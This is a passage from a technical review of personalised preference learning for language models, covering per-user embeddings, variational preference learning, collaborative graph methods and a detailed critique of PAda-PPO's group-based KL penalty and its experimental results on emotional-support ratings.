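*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces Personalized RLHF, which does not use a fixed list of preferences. It learns an embedding $e_u$ for each user $u$, a short series of vectors placed before the prompt as if they were extra tokens. If the user has written a description of herself, that is also part of the input. All users share the rest of the model.

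How the embeddings relate to one another depends on what the developer assumes about users:

- **Everyone is alike.** All users have the same embedding $e_0$, as in ordinary RLHF.
- **Everyone departs from a common taste.** Each user has $e_u = e_0 + o_u$, where $o_u$ is a personal offset.
- **Tastes are mixtures.** Each user has $e_u = \sum_k w_{u,k} v_k$, a weighted mixture of $K$ vectors that all users share. Someone can belong partly to several clusters, which MaxMin-RLHF doesn't allow.

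An unknown user gets the generic embedding $e_0$. To train it, the loss for the reward model counts every comparison twice:

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_A,u) - r(x,y_B,u)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_A,u_0) - r(x,y_B,u_0)\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_A$ is the reply the user preferred and $u_0$ is an unknown user. The term with weight $\alpha$ fits the comparison as the choice of the user who made it. The other term fits it as if an unknown user had made it, so the generic embedding represents the pooled preference of everyone in the data.

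The coefficient $\alpha$ divides the training between serving known users and serving unknown ones. It does not set a balance between the user and the group. After training, a known user's reward depends on her own embedding and is not weighed against a group reward, though other people still influence it through $e_0$ and the shared parameters.

PPO could train a policy on this reward, but Li and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) in their experiments, which needs neither a separate reward model nor PPO. DPO takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward, giving $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that cancels when comparing two replies. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Their experiments therefore test the embeddings but not PPO.

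### Empty summaries

For the summarisation test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on summaries of Reddit posts. They kept the ten annotators with the most comparisons and replaced their choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the reward implied by the trained policy was higher for the preferred summary.

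| Training | All ten | Prefer long | Prefer short | Unknown annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.91 | 74.82 | 25.10 | 55.37 |
| Personal offsets | 91.04 | 89.26 | 94.35 | 55.34 |
| Five clusters | 91.12 | 89.24 | 94.78 | 54.55 |
| Two clusters | 72.79 | 82.32 | 51.24 | 55.01 |

Both groups of known annotators benefited, the minority far more than the majority. Unknown annotators did not benefit, as expected. The result for two clusters is odd, because two vectors should have been enough for two kinds of annotator. A good solution may be easier to find in training when there are more vectors than necessary.

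The shared parts of the method were useful. Leaving $e_0$ out of the known users' embeddings lowered accuracy for those users from 91.04% to 88.88%. Setting $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the term for unknown users, raised known users' accuracy to 93.54%, but accuracy for unknown users then fluctuated wildly during training.

The policy wrote nothing for the three annotators who preferred short summaries. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behaviour, since an empty summary has the highest reward for someone who always prefers the shorter one. But the training data contained no empty summaries, and a real reader who likes brevity still wants a summary. This failure can occur when the objective contains only an individual reward. The KL penalty didn't prevent it, but a group reward for basic quality might have.

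These ten annotators supplied about 2,300 comparisons each, far more than most chat users will. A more realistic test used PRISM, a set of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, with only a handful of training comparisons per person. Llama-3-8B with personal offsets won 64.47% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, and with 100 clusters it won 65.79%. Both sides were given the users' descriptions of themselves. The test covered only 76 conversation turns from 20 users, GPT-4o was the judge, and a tie counted as a win for both sides, so an even match could score above 50%. A version with ten clusters and no descriptions won 51.32% on the same 20 users and 65.38% on a larger sample of 70. The results are encouraging but noisy, as the difference between those two samples shows.

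### How a personal reward slides back to the majority's

With few comparisons, the majority's preference can be the best available guess about a user who doesn't share it. Suppose 80% of users are of one type and 20% of another, and people choose their own type's favourite reply 60% of the time when the types disagree. A new user from the minority makes eight comparisons, but the types disagree on only three of them. Even if she makes the minority's choice all three times, the odds that she belongs to the minority are

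$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^3 \approx 0.84,$$

or a probability of about 46%. The majority's reward is still the better bet. More comparisons would correct the guess.

Training can also fail in a way that more comparisons from her may not fix, where the reward model stops using information about the user altogether. The best-documented case is variational preference learning, from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. Instead of storing an embedding for every user, this method trains an encoder that reads a few of her comparisons, $D_u$, and produces a probability distribution $q$ over vectors $z$. The reward model scores replies with a $z$ drawn from that distribution. A new user needs only to answer a few questions, with no further training. The objective is to maximise

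$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_A,z) - r(x,y_B,z)\big)\big] - \kappa\,\text{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The KL term here keeps every user's distribution close to the same standard normal distribution to prevent overfitting, and does not involve the policy.

Poddar and colleagues also try to make different people's scores comparable. They replace a reply's raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other replies in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. This puts everyone's scores on a common scale, but it assumes that equal changes in probability matter equally to everyone. The method improved the trained policies in simulated robot tasks, though with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from PPO. For language, they trained only reward models.

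Those reward models did well on UltraFeedback-P, a dataset whose simulated users each judge replies by one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two types of user and Llama 2 7B, they predicted 76.41% of choices, compared with 47.17% for a pooled reward. But Poddar and colleagues had removed the comparisons on which all the users agreed, so the pooled reward was unlikely to do better than random guessing.

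Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the method often fails on newer models. Early in training, the encoder's output is mostly noise. The reward model sees the whole prompt and reply, so it can predict the choices that most users share without using $z$. Once the reward model ignores $z$, encoding information in $z$ no longer improves its predictions, and the KL term pushes every user's distribution towards the same standard normal, a failure called posterior collapse. Everyone then gets the same reward.

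Reducing the KL weight $\kappa$ isn't a reliable fix. With Llama-3.2-3B and two types of user, 88% of the dimensions of $z$ varied between users when $\kappa$ was 0.000003, but none did when it was a tenth of that.

### Inventing an opposite for every user

The remedy that Kim and Kim propose, swap-guided preference learning, gives each user an imaginary opposite who made the reverse choice in every comparison. They had noticed that when variational preference learning worked, the average $z$ for the opposite was roughly the user's own with its sign reversed, while the spread stayed the same. When it collapsed, the two distributions were identical. They therefore add a loss that encourages the healthy pattern:

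$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu')\big) + \eta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell')\big).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\ell$ are the mean and the log-variance of the user's distribution, $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ are those of her opposite, and $\eta$ is a weight. If the encoder ignores which replies she chose, the two means are identical, so their cosine is 1 and the left-hand term reaches its maximum of 1. The term falls to 0 when the means point in opposite directions. The method also allows $z$ a more flexible distribution and adjusts how strongly $z$ affects the reward.

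With four types of user and Llama-3.1-8B, the new method predicted 62.21% of choices, compared with 57.14% for variational preference learning and 57.40% for a pooled reward. With two types, the new method predicted 63.71%, variational preference learning 62.66% and the pooled reward 62.59%. Variational preference learning barely improved on the pooled reward in the two-type test, even though 91% of the dimensions of $z$ varied between users. Such variation rules out total collapse, but it doesn't show that the reward model makes good use of $z$.

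Kim and Kim tested only how well the rewards predict choices and trained no policy on them. Their loss also can't supply information that a user hasn't given, for example when the user has made only eight comparisons.

### Learning from people with similar answers

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) fills that gap with other users' comparisons. It builds a graph that links each user to the replies they liked and disliked, and a graph neural network passes information along the links. If Anna and Ben both often agree with a third user, their embeddings move closer together, even if they have never judged the same reply. Online shops use the same principle to recommend products.

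The reward model then combines a shared part with a part that depends on the user. It leaves the language model's original weights $W_0$ frozen and adds small trainable matrices, known as LoRA adapters:

$$W_u = W_0 + A_sB_s + w_{u,k}\,A_kB_k.$$

All users share the adapter $A_sB_s$. Each user's embedding also selects one of eight further adapters, $k$, and sets its strength $w_{u,k}$. Since users with similar preferences tend to get the same adapter, the personal part is closer to a reward for a group of users that the system finds by itself.

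CoPL can add a new user without retraining. It finds existing users who liked a reply that she liked and computes her reward from an average of their embeddings, giving more weight to those whose predicted preferences best explain her choices.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of UltraFeedback-P with 10,000 simulated users. The table shows how often (%) reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, correctly predicted choices between new replies.

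| Reward model | Two types, 8 comparisons per user | Four types, 16 comparisons per user |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 61.82 | 56.15 |
| Variational preference learning | 61.11 | 56.04 |
| CoPL | 63.81 | 62.57 |
| Separate model per type, with types known | 64.53 | 61.52 |

CoPL scored 63.92% and 61.62% for 100 new users, almost the same as for existing ones. The pooled reward model was 61.82% accurate overall. Its accuracy was 74.52% on comparisons where the two types of user agreed, but 49.86%, about chance, where they disagreed. Variational preference learning got 72.73% and 50.26%, so both methods had learned the preferences users share but not how they differ.

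Most of CoPL's advantage comes from the network of users. With four user types, replacing the network's embeddings with ordinary learned ones cut accuracy from 62.57% to 56.75%, close to that of the pooled reward. Replacing the shared and selected adapters with a single larger one cut it only to 62.28%, which is within the noise. The experiment therefore strongly supports learning from similar users but provides little evidence for splitting the reward model into shared and personal parts.

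The difficulty of judging new text is still the main limit on accuracy. With four types of user, the graph neural network predicted 90% of held-out choices for replies already in the network. The language model had to judge replies it had never seen, and even separate models for each known type of user got only 61.52% right. Choi and colleagues suspect that their language models were too small to pick up subtle differences between replies.

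The network also needs different people to judge the same replies. In the two-type test, 10,000 users made about 80,000 judgements on 25,993 pairs, or roughly three per pair. In ordinary chat, each reply goes to one person, so users' judgements would almost never overlap, and a developer would have to ask users to rate a common set of examples.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, leave the borrowing until it is time to score a reply. Their reward model writes a profile of the user and a set of criteria, then gives the reply a score. It does this $m$ times from the user's own history and once from the history of each of $n$ similar users, and adds the two averages:

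$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j^{\text{similar}}.$$

The extra scoring from both sources together improved accuracy by about 3%. But the two averages count equally no matter how much the system has learned about the user, so even if she has a long history and unusual tastes, her neighbours influence her reward as much as she does.

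## PAda-PPO: a user's rating as the reward, a group's model as the reference

PAda-PPO (preference-adaptive PPO), developed by Fu and colleagues at Kyoto University, also combines information about a user with information about people like her, but it does so in the PPO update itself. It is the most direct attempt to optimise individual and group preferences jointly with PPO. The reward comes from the user's own rating, and the KL penalty is measured against the reference model for her group, either the majority or the minority.

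The policy reads a conversation between someone seeking emotional support and the person supporting them, and predicts how many stars the help-seeker gave the supporter's latest messages. It does not generate replies. Its purpose is to evaluate how well a dialogue system serves different people, so an output suits a user if it matches the rating that user gave.

### The ratings

The conversations come from ESConv, a public dataset of written chats. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, 2021) built it by pairing crowdworkers who had a problem to discuss with others they had trained as supporters. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants for the supporter's role passed the training. Before writing a message, the supporter picked one of eight strategies, such as asking a question, reflecting the other person's feelings or making a suggestion. After every two messages from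 the supporter, the help-seeker rated how helpful the messages were, from one to five stars.

The ratings are high, averaging 4.03 in the first part of a conversation and 4.44 in the last. The supporters' training is one reason, and the selection of conversations is probably another. Liu and colleagues' criteria for a high-quality conversation included a drop in the help-seeker's distress, so people the support didn't help are likely to be less common in the dataset than among the original volunteers.

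Fu and colleagues used 1,300 of these conversations and treated each one as a separate user. They kept 80% for training and split the rest between validation and testing, with no conversation in more than one part. Unlike Personalized RLHF, which stores a vector for each known user, PAda-PPO stores no information about users. It uses only the conversation so far, plus the type of problem and the emotion that the help-seeker reported beforehand. An individual preference in this method is therefore what one person seems to want in one conversation.

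### Explanations written with the answer in view

The method begins with a prompt that divides the prediction into four steps, with one sentence for each:

1. Infer what the help-seeker wants.
2. Name the supporter's main strategy.
3. Judge whether the strategy matches what the help-seeker wants.
4. Predict the rating, considering factors such as empathy and relevance.

The model then gives a score from 1 to 5 and a verdict: low satisfaction for 1 to 3, high for 4 or 5.

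Training a model to reason this way requires examples, but nobody had asked the help-seekers to explain their ratings. Fu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, write the explanations. They gave it the conversation and the real rating, and its fourth step was to explain that rating instead of predicting it. They call the result a chain of personalised reasoning, or CoPeR.

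In one conversation, the help-seeker wrote that drinking before bed had spoiled their sleep and left them tired the next day. The supporter asked whether they had lost their job because of it, and got two stars. GPT-4.1-mini's explanation was that the help-seeker wanted understanding and the supporter had focused too narrowly on the job. That may well be right, but GPT-4.1-mini had the rating in its input and had to write an explanation that fit it. In another conversation, a parent worried about a daughter's clothes gave five stars to a supporter who had merely restated the problem. GPT-4.1-mini wrote that the support only partly met the parent's need, and attributed the five stars to empathy.

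Some explanations are wrong. One help-seeker, who had said they were staying with family for the holidays, gave a one-star rating. GPT-4.1-mini attributed it partly to a failure to address academic pressure, which doesn't come up in the quoted exchange and presumably came from the problem type in the prompt. GPT-4.1-mini also had to name the supporter's strategy, and its answer matched the supporter's own choice about 63% of the time on the training data. The explanations are therefore one model's guesses about users' intents and reasons. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest collecting that information from users in future.

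Supervised fine-tuning then teaches a smaller model to produce the explanation and the score. Every token has the same weight in the loss, so if the explanation is 100 tokens long, the score is one of 101 terms, and the model mostly learns to write explanations like GPT-4.1-mini's. PPO later shifts the emphasis to the score, because its reward depends on the score alone.

For PPO, Fu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter chat model, and trained it with LoRA adapters. They also prepared two versions whose training targets contained no explanations. One received the four-step prompt but learned to output only the score, and the other received a plain request for the score. They then trained all three versions with PPO.

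### Sorting users by perplexity

The group part of the method requires assigning each user to a group. For analysis, Fu and colleagues count a user as part of the majority if more than 60% of her ratings are four or five stars, but a working system would not have those ratings. They therefore developed M2PC (majority-minority preference-aware clustering), which sorts users by how well two language models predict their dialogues.

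The measure is perplexity. For a dialogue $D$ of $|D|$ words, it is

$$\text{PPL}(D) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{w \in D} \log P(w)\Big),$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability that the model gives to each word after the words before it. Suppose one model gives the four words of a very short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The perplexity is 2.83. If another model gives each word 0.25, the perplexity is 4, so the text goes to the first model. Both models start as copies of the fine-tuned one, and the procedure repeats two steps:

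- It assigns each user to the model with the lower perplexity on her dialogue.
- It fine-tunes each model further on the dialogues now assigned to it.

MaxMin-RLHF uses the same kind of alternation, but it compares how well two reward models explain a person's choices. Perplexity is a less direct sign of preference. A dialogue may have lower perplexity under one model because of its topic or vocabulary, regardless of what the user likes. If the text includes the rating, perplexity does reflect satisfaction, but then the system needs the very rating it is supposed to predict to choose the group. The published formula sums over the words of the dialogue without specifying whether they include the rating.

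Two identical copies would start with the same perplexity for any given user, so the procedure needs an initial division into groups. Fu and colleagues base this division on the ratings. They take the minority conversations and an equal number of randomly chosen majority ones, and divide each set at random into 20 clusters. Each cluster then moves between the groups as a whole, according to its average perplexity. The initial division uses group labels, although, as they emphasise, the reassignment does not.

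The clusters are also small, and their members are chosen at random, with only their label in common at the start. If the minority's share of the training data equals its 18.6% share overall, there are about 190 minority conversations, or roughly ten per cluster, and about 650 majority conversations are not used in this stage. A dissatisfied user whose dialogue fits the majority model can change groups only if the average for the rest of her cluster changes too. After two rounds, in the best setting, the majority had 23 clusters and the minority 17.

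During PPO, the system applies the perplexity test separately to each input, which is a pair of messages with the conversation before it. The same person can therefore get the majority's reference model for one rating and the minority's for the next. The test always selects just one model, however small the difference in perplexity, so 2.83 against 2.84 has the same effect as 2.83 against 4.

Other work puts group-specific models in the reward instead. *PAFO* (2026) fits a personalised reward model to everyone's comparisons, then trains it further on the minority's data to get a specialised version. It uses group labels given in advance. This avoids the uncertainty of clustering but requires information that M2PC is designed to work without.

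### Reward and penalty

The PPO stage follows a method for teaching language models to solve mathematics problems. Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions, then let it write its own and rewarded it when the final answer was correct. This needs no learned reward model, because the correct answers are already in the data. Fu and colleagues replace the answer to the problem with the user's rating $y$ and compare it with the predicted score $s$. The reward for the last token is then

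$$r_T = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s = y,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

All earlier tokens get zero reward. The individual reward is thus a check against one recorded rating and needs no estimate of a user's taste. It is also stricter than the final evaluation, which only separates high satisfaction from low. If the user gave five stars, predicting four earns −1, just as predicting one does, but the evaluation would count the four as correct.

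This reward doesn't depend on the explanation, which can cause problems. When Luong and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions, their policy miscalculated the area of a rhombus as 172 but still received the full reward because it then picked the correct option, C, which was 198. They found that rewarding faulty reasoning held training back, and they attribute this to the small number of possible answers. PAda-PPO has five possible ratings, as many as their questions had options, so a policy can easily reach the right rating through a mistaken account of what the user wanted.

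The group enters through the penalty. At every token, the system subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model for the chosen group $g$:

$$r_t^{\text{total}} = r_t - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref},g}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

Fu and colleagues argue that using a single reference model introduces its own bias. Fine-tuning on everybody's data produces a model that fits the majority best, and a penalty for diverging from that model discourages the policy from learning how the minority's preferences differ. Most work on diverse preferences changes the reward and leaves this bias in place.

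The penalty had a similar role much earlier. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue stories in a given style, using a single reference model throughout. People judged only the style, and the penalty was there partly to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference model therefore supplied a part of the task that the reward left out, as it does in PAda-PPO, where that part is a group's preferences.

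In the 2019 method, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the penalty is zero at first. In PAda-PPO, however, the policy starts as the fine-tuned model, while the two reference models have had further training on their own groups. The penalty is therefore above zero from the first batch, and reducing it moves the policy towards the group's model even before the policy has learned anything from the ratings.

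The formulas condition the policy on the group, but none of the published prompts contains a group label. The group seems to influence the policy only during training, through the penalty. After training, the policy must infer from the conversation alone whether the user is a generous or a sparing rater.

### The update and its settings

The rest is the PPO update described at the start. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum of prediction errors collapses into a simple expression for the advantage:

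$$\hat{A}_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\, r_T \;-\; \beta\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\gamma^{\,l}\,\text{KL}_{t+l} \;-\; V(s_t).$$

Here $T$ is the position of the last token. The first term contains the user's rating, the sum contains the divergence from the group's model, and the value model's prediction $V(s_t)$ is the baseline. The usual clipped objective uses this advantage, with $\epsilon = 0.2$.

The value model is a single linear layer on top of the policy's last layer, so it needs hardly any extra memory. Luong and colleagues tried a separate value model in *ReFT* and got almost the same accuracy, 75.15% against 75.28%, at twice the memory and computation. In PAda-PPO, training reduces the value loss

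$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max\Big(\big(V - \hat{R}_t\big)^2,\; \big(V_{\text{old}} + \text{clip}(V - V_{\text{old}}, -\epsilon, \epsilon) - \hat{R}_t\big)^2\Big)\Big], \qquad \hat{R}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}.$$

This limits how far the value predictions move on each batch. Suppose the old prediction was 0.3 and the return was 1. A new prediction of 0.7 would have a squared error of 0.09, but it is clipped to 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. The loss uses the larger error, so moving the prediction beyond 0.5 does not reduce the loss further. The total loss is the policy loss plus 0.1 times the value loss.

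The table compares the settings with those for reasoning in ordinary language in *ReFT*.

| Setting | Fu and colleagues | Luong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if right | +1 | 1 |
| Reward if wrong | −1 | 0, or 0.1 for a wrong number |
| Reference model | The group's model | The initial policy |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Clipping $\epsilon$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
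| $\lambda$ | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of value loss | 0.1 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 300 |

PAda-PPO's training run is short, at five passes, and its learning rate is more than 300 times smaller than the 0.0001 that Fu and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning. In *ReFT*, accuracy fell when PPO began and recovered only around the eighth pass, which Luong and colleagues attribute to the value layer starting from random weights. Passes through different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but the policy in PAda-PPO may not have trained long enough to change much in response to either the ratings or the group models.

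### One coefficient for two jobs

Nowhere does PAda-PPO multiply an individual reward by one weight and a group reward by another. If discounting is ignored, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r_T - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}_t \Big],$$

so the balance between user and group depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.2$, a total divergence of 5 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural) costs 1 and cancels the reward for a correct prediction. Spread over an explanation of 100 tokens, that is 0.05 nats per token. A divergence of this size arises when, in a choice between two words, the policy gives one of them a probability of 90% and the group's model gives it 78%. Small differences in wording can therefore use up the whole reward. Since a wrong prediction earns −1, changing a wrong prediction into a right one is worth 2, or 10 nats.

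PAda-PPO's penalty coefficient of 0.2 is four times as large as *ReFT*'s, while its reward gap between a right and a wrong answer is about twice as large, so its penalty is roughly twice as strong relative to the available reward. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods for chat models, used 0.05 in most of its PPO runs after trying values from 0.01 to 0.05, but it is a less useful comparison because its rewards came from learned models on a different scale.

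When the policy predicts a score, clear evidence about the user can still outweigh the penalty for departing from the group's reference model. In the data of Fu and colleagues, minority users gave five stars to 10% of messages that asked questions or offered practical help, and three stars to 55%. Majority users gave five stars to 58% and three to 8%. Suppose each group's reference model gives the scores these probabilities, and the policy is 90% sure of five stars and otherwise predicts three. The penalty for that one token is 0.36 with the minority's reference model and 0.08 with the majority's. If the user does give five stars, the policy's expected reward is 0.8. Copying the minority's pattern would avoid the penalty but earn −0.8 on average. When the conversation contains little evidence either way, the policy loses less reward by staying near the group's pattern, so the penalty works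 much like a second reward.

Lowering $\beta$ in PAda-PPO gives more weight to individuals, but it can also destabilise training. When Luong and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero in a test with solutions written as programs, training collapsed and accuracy fell to zero. Controlling the two effects separately would require one penalty for diverging from a common model and another for diverging from the group's model, each with its own coefficient.

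A fixed $\beta$ sets the penalty for each nat of divergence from the group's model, but it doesn't determine how close the policy stays to that model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments, they adjusted the coefficient automatically to reach a chosen distance. Fu and colleagues kept theirs at 0.2 and used a single seed, so a second run with the same settings might have balanced individual and group preferences differently.

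### How discounting favours the group

The discount also shifts the balance between reward and penalty within each explanation. The figures below are calculated from the published settings and do not appear in the paper. They assume a divergence of 0.05 nats at every token and compare the discounted reward for a correct prediction with the discounted penalties from the current token onward.

| Tokens before the score | Reward | Penalties |
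|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Only about 8% of the final reward remains fifty tokens before the score, since $0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$. The penalty applies at every token, so the nearest penalties are barely discounted. Beyond about 35 tokens from the score, the penalties outweigh the reward. Without discounting, the reward at fifty tokens would be 1.00 and the penalties would total 0.51.

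The user's rating therefore mainly trains the end of the explanation, and the group's model mainly trains the beginning. This is unfortunate because the beginning covers what this particular person wants. Four sentences could easily run to a hundred tokens, and this most personal step would then receive less than 1% of the reward. The problem hardly affects the versions of the policy that output only a score, but it does affect the version with explanations, the only one on which PAda-PPO scored below ordinary PPO.

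The value model can't make up for the loss, because it learns to predict the same discounted rewards. Fu and colleagues cite both *ReFT* and Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper for their settings, but the 2019 paper used a discount of 1. Setting $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ would leave the product $\gamma\lambda$ unchanged, but the value model would then predict the full final reward from any point, so an early sentence that made a correct score more likely would get credit immediately. Decay over long reasoning is a recognised problem with PPO. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of training methods for reasoning, describes two later variants, VC-PPO and VAPO, that reduce it by calculating advantages separately for the policy and the value model.

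## What the PAda-PPO experiments found

On the test conversations, PAda-PPO scored higher than ordinary PPO with two versions of Llama-3-8B and lower with a third. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The group models show much larger gains, but those gains depend on how Fu and colleagues defined the groups.

### Who counts as a minority user

The ESConv conversations contain 38,365 messages, and the 8:1:1 split leaves about 130 conversations each for validation and testing. More than 60% of a majority user's ratings must be high (four or five stars). This rule puts 81.4% of conversations in the majority and 18.6% in the minority, so the test set has only about 24 minority conversations.

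The experiments treat each conversation as a separate user, but some people took part more than once. When Liu and colleagues described the dataset, it had 1,053 conversations from 532 help-seekers. The same person could therefore appear in both the training and test data, or be counted in the majority for one conversation and the minority for another.

A bigger problem is that the rule defines the groups by the same ratings that the model has to predict. In Fu and colleagues' table of ratings by support strategy, 92% of the majority's ratings are high, compared with 37% of the minority's, so anyone who knows a user's group can guess most of the ratings.

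Some users would also land in the minority by chance, because a conversation has only about five or six ratings. If every rating had the same 81.5% chance of being high, 23% of conversations with five ratings would count as minority, and 8% of those with six. Chance can't explain all the minority conversations, because about half of their ratings would then be high, and only 37% are. But a low average might mean that the help-seeker had unusual tastes, rated everyone harshly or got a poor supporter, and the rule doesn't distinguish between these.

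To show that majority and minority users have different tastes, Fu and colleagues compare ratings of emotional support, such as reassurance, with ratings of questions and practical help. Majority users gave high ratings to 94% of the emotional support and 91% of the rest, while minority users gave them to 44% and 33%. The gap is wider for the minority, but the majority had little room to go above 91%. The odds of a high rating were about 1.5 times as high for emotional support as for the rest in the majority, and 1.6 times as high in the minority. Both groups therefore prefer emotional support to nearly the same degree, and differ mainly in how generously they rate.

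Users can have opposite tastes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that 42% of users prefer a reply without a table, although a user with average tastes slightly prefers one with a table. Users who like tables and users who don't could both give mostly fours and fives, and the 60% rule would then put them in the same group.

Grouping people by what they want avoids this. In *PB-GRPO*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) grouped simulated users by a hidden preference, such as wanting someone to listen or wanting advice, and used the groups to scale advantages in GRPO. Their method's success rate with 100 new simulated users was 64%, compared with 55% for ordinary GRPO. One language model both played the users and judged the conversations, so the result may not carry over to people.

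### How to read the scores

All the results are F1 scores for telling high ratings from low ones (three stars or fewer). For low ratings, precision is the share of "low" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of low ratings that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The same calculation gives an F1 for high ratings. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, while weighted F1 weights each by how common that rating is. Only about 18.5% of ratings are low, so always predicting "high" gives a weighted F1 of about 0.73 but a macro F1 of only 0.45. Guessing at random, with low and high in the same proportions as the actual ratings, scores a macro F1 of 0.50.

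### PAda-PPO against ordinary PPO

Of the three versions of the model described earlier, one is simply asked for a score, one is given a prompt that sets out the reasoning steps, and one is given the same prompt with GPT-4.1-mini's explanations as training targets.

| Version | Measure | Fine-tuning only | Then PPO | Then PAda-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Macro F1 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
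| | Weighted F1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| | F1, low ratings | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| | F1, high ratings | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning prompt | Macro F1 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| | Weighted F1 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | F1, low ratings | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| | F1, high ratings | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| With explanations | Macro F1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| | Weighted F1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| | F1, low ratings | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
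| | F1, high ratings | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

PAda-PPO averages a macro F1 of 0.59 and PPO averages 0.57, but both have a best result of 0.61. A developer who could pick the best version would therefore gain no macro F1 from the group models.

The largest gain came with the reasoning prompt. The published scores imply that PPO found roughly 16% of the low ratings and PAda-PPO roughly 35%, and that a little over a third of each model's "low" predictions were correct. PAda-PPO improved mainly by predicting "low" more often, which is useful to a developer looking for dissatisfied users. But GPT-4.1-mini, with no training, had an F1 of 0.40 on low ratings, higher than any model in the table. Its macro F1 was only 0.53 because it also labelled many satisfied users as dissatisfied.

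The validation set has 766 rated exchanges. If the test set is about the same size, each macro F1 has a standard error of about 0.02, and probably more because ratings from one conversation resemble each other. The models also choose their words partly at random, which adds noise. The fine-tuned model with explanations scored 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55 on the same validation data in different tables. All training used a single random seed. A difference of 0.02 in either direction could therefore be noise, and only the gain of 0.06 stands out.

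The table also doesn't show whether minority users benefited, because Fu and colleagues don't split these results by user group. They describe the gain with the reasoning prompt as an improvement for the "minority class", but that class consists of low ratings. About 35% of low ratings come from majority users, so either group could have benefited.

### Why it lost with explanations

Fu and colleagues attribute the loss to GPT-4.1-mini's explanations. They argue that if an explanation conflicts with the group the system has chosen, the KL penalty rises and training becomes unstable.

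The explanations are noisy. Fu and colleagues checked whether the match described in each explanation fitted the actual rating of the support. A full match should go with four or five stars, a partial match with two or three, and no match with one. Only 74% of the training explanations passed. But ordinary PPO started from the same model and used the same noisy explanations, and it improved macro F1 from 0.58 to 0.61. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain the loss, which would have to come from a clash with the group models. Those models appear to have learned from the same kind of explanation, and the next results show that they did best with it.

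Length is a simpler possible reason why PAda-PPO lost. Because of the discounting, a long explanation gives the group's model more influence than a bare score does, even when nothing conflicts. Fu and colleagues publish no record of the penalty during training that could separate the two possible reasons. Applying the group penalty only to the score would help, because if PAda-PPO still lost, length would not be the reason. Another test would be whether PAda-PPO loses mainly in conversations where the explanation and the chosen group disagree. The difference is only 0.02, though, so it may not reflect a real effect.

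### The group models and a simple rule

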